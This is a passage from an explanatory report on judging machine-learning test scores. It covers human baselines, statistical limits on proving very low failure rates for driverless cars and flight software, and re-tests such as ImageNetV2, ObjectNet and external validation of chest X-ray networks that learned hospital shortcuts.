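On the normalized scale, a network that plays no better than random key presses scores 0, and one that matches the human tester scores 100. The researchers counted anything above 75 as human-level, a looser standard than matching the tester, and the network met it on 29 of the 49 games. It scored over 2,500 on Video Pinball but 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take many correct steps before earning any points. An average over games like these mostly reflects the few with very high scores.

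In 2020 DeepMind, the laboratory behind the 2015 system, reported an agent that beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in a larger set. But that baseline was modest. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared the leading agents of the time with human world records instead and found that they fell far short on most games. Whether an Atari agent counts as "superhuman" can therefore depend on whether it is compared with a person who had two hours of practice or several years.

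In drone racing, pilots steer small drones through a series of gates at high speed while watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller called Swift in simulation and refined it with data from real flights. They then raced it, using physical drones, against three human champions who had practiced on the track for a week. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

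Swift was slower than its opponent in only two of its ten losses. In four it collided with the other drone, and in four it hit a gate. The researchers noted that a change in the lighting could make Swift fail, because its vision depended on the surroundings looking much as they had during training. A human pilot whose drone survived a crash could carry on racing, but Swift had never learned to recover from one. Swift also had some advantages over the pilots, including a much shorter reaction time and readings from motion sensors that they didn't have.

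In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera on a course set up by outside organizers. This makes it less likely that Swift's result depended on one laboratory and one track. But racing rewards a very different balance of speed and caution from most drone work. A pilot who wins 60% of races and crashes in a third of them may have a good season, but no regulator would accept that crash rate for parcel deliveries over a crowded street.

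### What reviewers found wrong with human baselines

Romero and colleagues take their list of flaws in human baselines from a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, who examined 115 baselines from tests of language models and similar systems. The 2015 ImageNet comparison has all of these flaws. It relied on one annotator, scored the network on 100,000 images and the person on 1,500, and gave no margin of error, although the network's lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the human baseline.

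Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Most of the benchmarks they reviewed had no human baseline. Without one, it is easy to assume that people would get nearly everything right.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked that assumption for nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humor, moral judgment and other people's beliefs. They gave 30 questions from each to a pool of 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Participants answered with sliders instead of picking an option, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a model that scored 90% on these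 benchmarks would mainly be better than people at predicting the benchmark makers' answers.

Ying and colleagues also separate human-level from human-like performance. A human-like system makes the same kinds of mistakes as people and is uncertain in the same cases. Being human-like hardly matters for a theorem prover and may even be a drawback. It matters more when people work alongside a system, because they can more easily predict where a human-like one will go wrong. GoogLeNet was close to human-level on ImageNet, but its trouble with small objects and color filters shows that it was not human-like.

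Romero and colleagues propose to replace the many separate baselines with one scale for the whole human population. They define the difficulty of a question as

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of all living people who would answer it correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A model that copes with level 3 in reasoning but only level 1 in another ability would get a profile instead of a single verdict. The researchers use 18 such scales and fit a separate base for each, so that a given level is equally rare whatever the ability. On their early results, current models stand higher in knowledge than in other abilities when both are compared with people.

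Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so *p* has to be an estimate. The researchers started from the success rates of known groups, such as the teenagers who take international school tests, then used a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, given its ages, schooling and languages. They checked the method by predicting the results of a whole sample from those of a subgroup, and with the best prompts the errors were small. There is no existing data to check the final step, from the samples to everyone alive.

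A scale that compares networks with the general population would help readers compare benchmarks. It is less useful for judging safety, because a hospital would be choosing between a network and a trained radiologist. Almost nobody can read a chest scan, so a network could do much better than the average person and still do far worse than the radiologist whose work it would take over.

### What a sound comparison needs

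If a test will be used to decide whether to deploy a network, the human baseline should come from people who would otherwise do the job. The test should include enough of them to show how much their performance varies, because individuals can differ widely. The two ImageNet annotators' scores were seven percentage points apart, a larger gap than the one between either annotator and GoogLeNet on the images that annotator and the network had both labelled. If people doing the job can consult reference books, ask colleagues or take a second look, the people in the test should be able to do the same.

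The network and the person should be tested on the same items, in the form they take in real work, such as a document for a translator or a patient for a doctor. The raters should be able to recognize good work and should not know whether the network or the person produced it. When either one disagrees with the answer key, someone should check the key, with equal care for both. If reviewers check only the network's apparent errors, its score can rise while the person's stays the same.

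A claim of parity also requires researchers to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If they choose two percentage points in missed fractures, they should test enough scans to show that the true difference is probably smaller than that, instead of reporting that they found no significant difference. They should also publish the errors by kind and severity. GoogLeNet's overall error rate was close to a person's, and without the list of its mistakes, no one could have known that so many involved small objects.

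Even a comparison that meets all these conditions tests the network and the person separately, though in many workplaces they will work together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test the pair. They cite an experiment in which making a system more accurate on its own could leave the team worse off, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. They also cite a study in which a person and a model appraising medical evidence together were more accurate than either alone. The team's performance therefore can't be worked out from the two separate scores.

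The main objection to testing with people is that recruiting them takes far longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing: cheap tests of every new model on its own, simulated users for quick trials of a design, and real participants for systems close to release. They would use simulated users only for early screening, since a language model playing a user probably shows too little of the tiredness, bias and variety of real people. They also accept that some systems, such as driverless cars, need thorough testing on their own. Even so, people share the road with these cars, and operators monitor the fleet.

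## What statistics allow one to infer from a test score

Even a well-designed test covers a limited number of cases. If those cases are a random sample of the ones the network will handle in use, a tester can calculate how high its failure rate could still be. A few thousand cases are enough to estimate typical benchmark error rates accurately. But safety engineers ask for failure rates so low that confirming them can require more cases than anyone could run.

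### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of all cases, and a tester picks *n* cases independently and at random. The network has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting any one case right, and (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of getting them all right. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

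Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

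"95% confidence" here means that a network with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the network's failure rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

If a network got all 50,000 validation images right in ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, the bound would be 3/50,000, or 6 errors in 100,000 images. A perfect score couldn't rule out that error rate, which would mean about two mistakes an hour for a camera network that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour.

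For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one machine running day and night about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines about 342 years. A single failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

The rule also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The trials must be independent and come from the conditions of use, the system must not change during the test, and somebody must notice every failure. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so an hour of driving without a mistake, recorded as 36,000 frames, provides far fewer than 36,000 independent trials.

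### Miles without a death

The best-known application of this reasoning is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the 2013 death rate on US roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

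This is the most favorable case because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more miles. The last row of the table gives the distance at which a fleet that really was 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test.

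| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

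A company can collect good evidence about crashes long before it has any about deaths, though fewer crashes need not mean fewer deaths. The death rate for human drivers is also uncertain because it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if a fleet of self-driving cars needed decades to show that it was safer, the rate it had to beat could change in the meantime.

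Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before release. Large fleets have since made the requirement in the first row of the table easier to meet. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, assumed 50,000 rides a week and estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to cover the roughly 300 million miles that the rule of three requires. At the half a million rides a week that Waymo has since reached, it would need about two years. But Waymo drives those miles with passengers on public roads, so the evidence arrives after release. Koopman also points out that the calculation assumes no software update ever adds a defect, and that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat.

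### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars, when computers began to fly aircraft. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

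One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Such curves flatten, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so fixing each one lowers the failure rate less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

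Butler and Finelli found a partial exception for systems that receive input infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of the 1.14 million years needed for a fast flight system. A network that reads a few scans a day might also be tested quickly, since it can process thousands of images a minute, but testers would have to find billions of fresh, representative scans with known correct answers.

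Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route, which means that they began with a degree of belief and updated it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they calculated the chance that a system will run for a further *t* hours without failing, after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours in which it has not failed:

chance = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)

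If a system has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without one is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. This doesn't mean that very reliable software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from years of service in many copies.

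### Evidence from before the test

Besides the test score, engineers know how they built a system, what its simulations showed and how similar systems have performed. A Bayesian calculation can include all of this as a prior belief. But the assessor must normally specify a complete probability distribution, and may choose a convenient one that makes the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". It then uses the distribution that fits this belief and leads to the least favorable conclusion.

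Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. Their assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. The least favorable distribution puts the other 10% of belief just above the human rate, where it is hardest to rule out. The odds that the car is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95% sure, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to raise them by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's distance, is enough.

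An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and must raise them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure. The method therefore reduces the miles required only for people who already have good reason to expect a safe car.

The main dispute is over what could justify being 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from simple backup systems without a network, which engineers can check by established methods. Littlewood and Strigini had doubted that a good development process could provide it. If nothing was known about a process beforehand and it has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of *n* attempts, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 92%, which would be enough here, but one success gives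 only 67%. No maker of driverless cars has finished ten systems whose death rates turned out to be a hundredth of the human rate.

Conservative inference can also require far more evidence after failures. Zhao and colleagues assumed 43 deaths over the roughly 5 billion miles that RAND's method would need to show a 20% improvement. Even with the strong prior belief, their method then required 79 billion miles. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes cases in which no amount of later success can make up for one failure. This happens when much of the confidence came from the chance that the software had no faults, a possibility that a single failure rules out.

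The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned maneuver. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They found that if the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can make a dangerously optimistic claim. Classifying the failures is hard because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it.

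In practice, companies put a few cars on the road and use their safe miles to justify adding more. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues argue this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable and propose using conservative inference to limit the risk at each stage. The first stage still relies more on prior belief than on evidence, and other road users bear the risk if that belief is wrong.

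### When the cases in use differ from the test

All these calculations assume that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the cases in the test. When they don't, there is still a simple mathematical guarantee:

error in use ≤ test error + total variation distance

Here "test error" means the true error rate on the test distribution, which a finite test can only estimate. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution and the distribution in use give to the same set of cases. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common. The cases that a network gets wrong form a set, and no set can become more probable in use by more than the total variation distance, so the error rate in use can exceed the test error by at most that distance. Each case has to include its right answer,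 so that a change in what counts as right also counts as a shift.

In the worked example at the start of this report, rare cases grew from 1% to 5% of all cases. If nothing else changed, the distance is 0.04. The network's test error was 2.8%, so its error in use can be at most 6.8%. The actual error in use was 5.9%. The bound works well here because the example has two kinds of case with known shares.

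Nobody knows the distance for photographs. Two batches of pictures from the same street will have no image in common, pixel for pixel, so counting matches would put the distance at its maximum even if nothing had changed. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If a new camera leaves a faint mark in the corner of every picture, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees only an error rate of at most 100%, though the network may work as well as before. A target of one failure in a billion cases would require a distance below one in a billion. Confirming that would take billions of cases from actual use, and a tester who had those could test the network on them directly.

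A more practical method is to divide the cases into groups, measure the failure rate in each, and weight the results by how common each group will be in use. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, tested this method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The runs differed in the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 test runs the robot succeeded 90.35% of the time, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%. The researchers sorted these runs into 1,000 groups, from which they accurately predicted the results under four new sets of conditions. For example, all the collisions had occurred with goals at least 38 inches away, so a robot whose goals are all within 30 inches should hardly ever collide.

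The method requires testers to know everything that affects the outcome and how often each combination will occur. O'Brien and colleagues left images for later work because a description such as "a tree in the rain" fits many different pictures. Dividing the runs into groups also quickly leaves few in each. Each of the 1,000 groups had about 100 runs, so by the rule of three a group with no collisions could still have a collision rate of 3%. Using ten variables instead of three, divided equally finely, would produce 10 billion groups.

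When nobody can measure the shift, an assessor can still state a belief about it. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for their 95% claim, and then moves to another city or gets new software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the change did no harm, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs another 170 million or so, more than the original 69 million.

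### Networks with the same score

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it on the same data produces a different network, which may have the same test score but behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of networks that differed only in such random choices. Within each set, the networks scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, but their scores differed much more on harder tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

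Suppose two networks learn to detect pedestrians from pictures of open streets. One relies mostly on legs and the other on heads and shoulders. Both cues work in every test picture, so the networks get the same score. On a street lined with parked cars, which hide people's legs, the first network misses pedestrians that the second one finds. Nothing in the training procedure favored the better cue, and no one can tell from the score which network learned it.

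If each case has one right answer, at least one of two networks must be wrong whenever they disagree. Two networks with error rates of *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> can therefore disagree on at most *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> of the test distribution, which is 6% of cases if each is 97% accurate. Two nearly perfect networks agree almost everywhere on the test distribution, but they could disagree any amount of the time elsewhere. A larger test of the same kind would make the scores more precise without revealing how the networks differ elsewhere. To find that out, testers need cases in which the possible cues point to different answers, and to build those they must first guess what the cues are.

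Underspecification makes retraining riskier than one would infer from the scores. If a company retrains its network on the same data and gets the same score, the old network's safety record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Underspecification doesn't imply that a given network will do badly in use, since some networks from the same training procedure may do very well.

### 97.0% accuracy and one error in a billion

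The National Academies illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering with two numbers, both of which need correcting. They give the accuracy of "today's best-performing computer vision algorithm" on ImageNet as 97.0%, and describe an error rate of one in a billion, or 99.9999999% accuracy, as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone.

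The first number comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). The first guess of their best network, EfficientNet-B7, matched the official label for 84.3% of the images, and one of its top five guesses matched for 97.0%. (The conference version gives 84.4% and 97.1%.) A car has to act on a single interpretation, and by that standard the network's error rate was 15.7%, not 3%, though faults in ImageNet's labels account for part of this. The network was also six years old when the Academies published their report in 2025. It may not have been the best even in 2019, since Tan and Le left out of their comparison combinations of several networks and networks first trained on billions of Instagram pictures.

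The second number has no unit. In aviation, the limit of one in a billion is per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement excluded software faults, so even there it was not a standard that programs had to meet. Converting an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour takes two more numbers:

harmful failures per hour = decisions per hour × errors per decision × share of errors that cause harm

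At an error rate of 3%, the camera that makes 36,000 decisions an hour makes 1,080 errors an hour. If every error caused harm, the camera would have to make fewer than one error in 36 trillion decisions to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours. On that assumption, the Academies' comparison understates the gap by a factor of 36,000. But most errors, such as a single mislabeled frame, cause no harm. With 1,080 errors an hour, the system would meet the limit if fewer than about one error in a trillion led to a catastrophe, but accuracy scores don't measure that share.

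The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours is also much stricter than the rate human drivers achieve. Their rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles an hour is about one death in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the aviation limit. A driverless car could therefore be far safer than a human driver and still not meet that limit.

The Academies' main point still holds after these corrections. Just to match human drivers, a car whose camera makes 1,080 errors an hour could let only about one in 4 billion of those errors kill someone. Halving the camera's error rate would only change that to one in 2 billion. Most of the safety has to come from the rest of the system, such as radar or a way to detect when the camera's output is uncertain, and this is what the Academies recommend.

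## Re-tests on newly collected data

The surest way to find out whether a test score holds beyond its test distribution is to run the unchanged network on newly collected cases with known answers and compare the new score with the old one. Some researchers copy the original collection method as closely as they can. Others collect cases in a new place where somebody may want to use the network, such as another hospital. The new score is usually lower, with drops ranging from less than one percentage point to about sixty. A drop is fairly easy to measure but hard to explain, and researchers have been arguing about the cause of the best-known one since 2019.

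### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the benchmark, now called ImageNetV2. They took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and used only pictures uploaded in about the same period. They gave crowd workers the original instructions, kept 10,000 images, and tested published networks from a decade of research on them. Every network was less accurate than on the original test set, in most cases by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per image, and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess drop was about as large as the field's gains over five years.

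The researchers divided the possible causes into three parts:

change in score = over-tuning to the old test + difference between the old and new cases + chance

With 10,000 images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop in accuracy. The results also count against over-tuning, which had seemed a more likely cause. Researchers had been trying out designs on the same 50,000 validation images for years and keeping whatever scored best, so part of each score might have applied only to those images. If that had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A similar re-test of CIFAR-10, the benchmark of small photographs, gave the same pattern. The best network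 there lost only 3 points, while the weakest lost more than 12.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the images themselves. When Recht and colleagues filled the new set with the easiest candidates, those that the most crowd workers had matched to the label, networks scored almost the same as on the original test. The researchers concluded that networks cope badly with images only slightly harder than the original ones. This also weakens the 2015 claim of human-level performance on ImageNet, which rested on a lead of 0.16 points, because the choice of which valid photographs to include could change a network's five-guess score by 6 points.

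### People on the same images

If the new images were harder, people might do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this on five of the paper's authors. The five trained on other ImageNet photographs, wrote a guide to the confusing categories, then labeled 1,000 images from each set, mixed in random order. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

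| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (network) | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp (network) | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (network, also trained on a billion Instagram pictures) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people scored within a point of their original result, while all 72 networks the team tested lost 5 to 8 points. Person A did worse than two of the three networks in the table on the old images but beat all three on the new ones.

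Persons A, B and C had seen the test images about a year earlier, when they helped write the list of valid labels. D and E had not, and their scores held up just as well, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. But all five were researchers who spent months studying the categories and a median of 36 hours on the test, so we can't infer much about ordinary people from their scores. They also had little trouble with either set, which makes a small difference in difficulty harder to detect.

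### Faults in the new test set

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new images were harder than Recht and colleagues had intended. To match the two sets in difficulty, Recht's team had asked about ten workers per image whether the label fitted, and had chosen new images with the same levels of agreement as the old ones. The pool of Flickr candidates contained many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. Because ten votes give only a rough estimate, some of these doubtful pictures got high agreement by chance.

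Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips each fair coin ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins look just like the rigged ones until they are flipped again.

The team then showed each image to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of them accepted the label for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had been slightly higher for the new set. Correcting for this explained about 8 points of the 11.7-point average drop. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, might come from over-tuning or from some other difference between the images. The correction explains how harder images got into the new set, but the drop still partly reflects a weakness in the networks, because trained people labeled those images about as well as the old ones.

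Later work looked at photographs with several valid labels. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) had a network propose 20 labels for every ImageNetV2 image and human annotators choose the ones that fitted. Nearly 48% of the images had at least two valid labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) followed up with 315 networks in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They found drops of 6 to 14 points when only the official label counted, and of 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted. Under the second rule, 78 networks dropped by less than one point. They concluded that most of the reported drop came from the scoring rule.

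This probably goes too far, because the labels for the two sets came from different projects. The project that relabeled the original images offered its annotators only eight suggestions per image, and found several valid labels on about 16% of the images. A network is more likely to be right when more labels are accepted, so networks were marked more generously on the new set. When Shankar and colleagues labeled samples of both sets themselves, they found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones, a much smaller difference. Volkov and colleagues, who relabeled the whole original set in 2026, found several on 33.3% of its images. Shankar's drop of 5 to 8 points is therefore a better estimate for the networks of that period, though some of the newer ones in the larger study may really lose less.

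Wrong labels are another problem, and they are especially common among the images that seem hardest. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 networks on ImageNet's original validation images and picked out the 1,892 that every network got wrong. According to the new labels, 61% of these had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. On ImageNetV2, the figure was 67% of 726 such images. Researchers who select a benchmark's "hardest" cases by keeping the images that networks get wrong will therefore include many mislabeled ones.

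Networks still do poorly on the hard images after those mistakes are removed. Guo took the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks had missed and tested 36 other networks on them. The 36 networks scored 23% on all of these images, and 45% on the 265 that relabeling had confirmed as showing only the labeled category. Wrong labels lower scores on both test sets, so they can explain the drop from the original set to the new one only if the new set has more of them.

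Recht and colleagues were right that the ranking of networks was still meaningful after years of tuning. But their figure of 11 to 14 points overstated what the networks had failed to learn. Later estimates suggest roughly 4 to 8 points for networks of that time, and perhaps less, because Engstrom's and Shankar's corrections address different faults and nobody has fully combined them.

### Unusual angles and unfamiliar places

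While ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble the old test, *ObjectNet*, a test set by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues from the same year, was designed to differ from it. Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where one expects chairs. Barbu's team paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. They collected 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, leading networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, even though most of the objects were in the center of the picture with nothing in front of them. The networks had apparently relied on the usual backgrounds and viewpoints.

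Networks trained on far more varied pictures have closed most of this gap. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of networks that Meta trained on billions of captioned web images. An intermediate version scored 83.3% on ImageNet, 77.8% on ImageNetV2 and 85.8% on the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The best network in the 2019 re-test had almost the same ImageNet score but reached only 72% on ImageNetV2, nearly 6 points lower.

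This is real progress, but it isn't a clean re-test, because Bolya and colleagues adjusted their training method to raise the average score on six benchmarks, including these three. Since ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were used in development, testing how such a network performs on unfamiliar photographs requires collecting new ones.

A model with a smaller drop can also have a lower score. Volkov and colleagues compared networks on photographs of drawings, toys and other likenesses of the real thing. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 9.8 points lower on these than on single-label images overall, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored only 2.3 points lower. But EfficientNetV2 got more of the likenesses right, 79% against 76%, because it scored higher on single-label images overall.

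Accuracy can drop much more when a network is used in a new place. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) discusses a network that names the animals in pictures from camera traps, which are cameras that a passing animal sets off. The network had learned from over 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from those studies, but 91% accurate on a collection from Canada and only 36% accurate on the collection where it did worst. These figures come from a 2020 paper by Michael Tabak and colleagues. A biologist who knew only the 97% figure couldn't have predicted how accurate the network would be in a new forest.

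O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of how well a network transfers are severely misleading except in tightly constrained settings. The ImageNet re-tests are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because scores on the old benchmark predicted almost perfectly which networks would do best on the new images. But O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also cite work on tracking the posture of birds in flocks, in which the networks with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate measurements. Benchmark scores probably give a fair ranking of networks on similar material but a poor estimate of how well any of them will perform elsewhere.

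They advise testing a network on one's own data before using it. This need not take long. With 200 labeled pictures from the new site, a biologist could measure an accuracy of 36% to within about 7 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 97%. However, the sample would be far too small to reveal a rare but serious error. The network may not give a warning either. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray says that a wildlife identification system can work badly and still seem very confident.

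### How a network learns a shortcut

In medicine, re-testing a finished system on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its data is called external validation. The best-known early example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, by John Zech and colleagues (2018), which used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

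Researchers trained one network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. X-rays contain traces of where they were taken, such as the way the scanner processes the image or the metal marker a technician places beside the patient to show left and right. These traces are so distinctive that a network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time.

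A network can greatly reduce its average training error by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher pneumonia score, and this may be easier than finding a faint shadow in a lung. The network is then using the hospital as a shortcut. This shortcut is useless at a third hospital, but an ordinary test can't reveal the problem because the held-out X-rays come from the same two hospitals as the training data, so the shortcut works just as well on them.

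Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The network scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The researchers also calculated that a program that ignored the lungs and ranked X-rays only by hospital would score 0.861. About nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five of those without it, so the hospital is usually enough to tell which X-ray in a pair shows pneumonia.

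None of this proves that the network used the shortcut, but a further experiment makes it likely. When the researchers widened the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, the network's score on held-out X-rays rose and its score in Indiana fell. In three of five comparisons, a network performed clearly worse at an outside hospital than at its own hospitals.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Developers needed X-rays of infected patients quickly, and many took them from one public collection and their uninfected examples from another, older one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way and got an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images, but only about 0.7 on X-rays from a different source.

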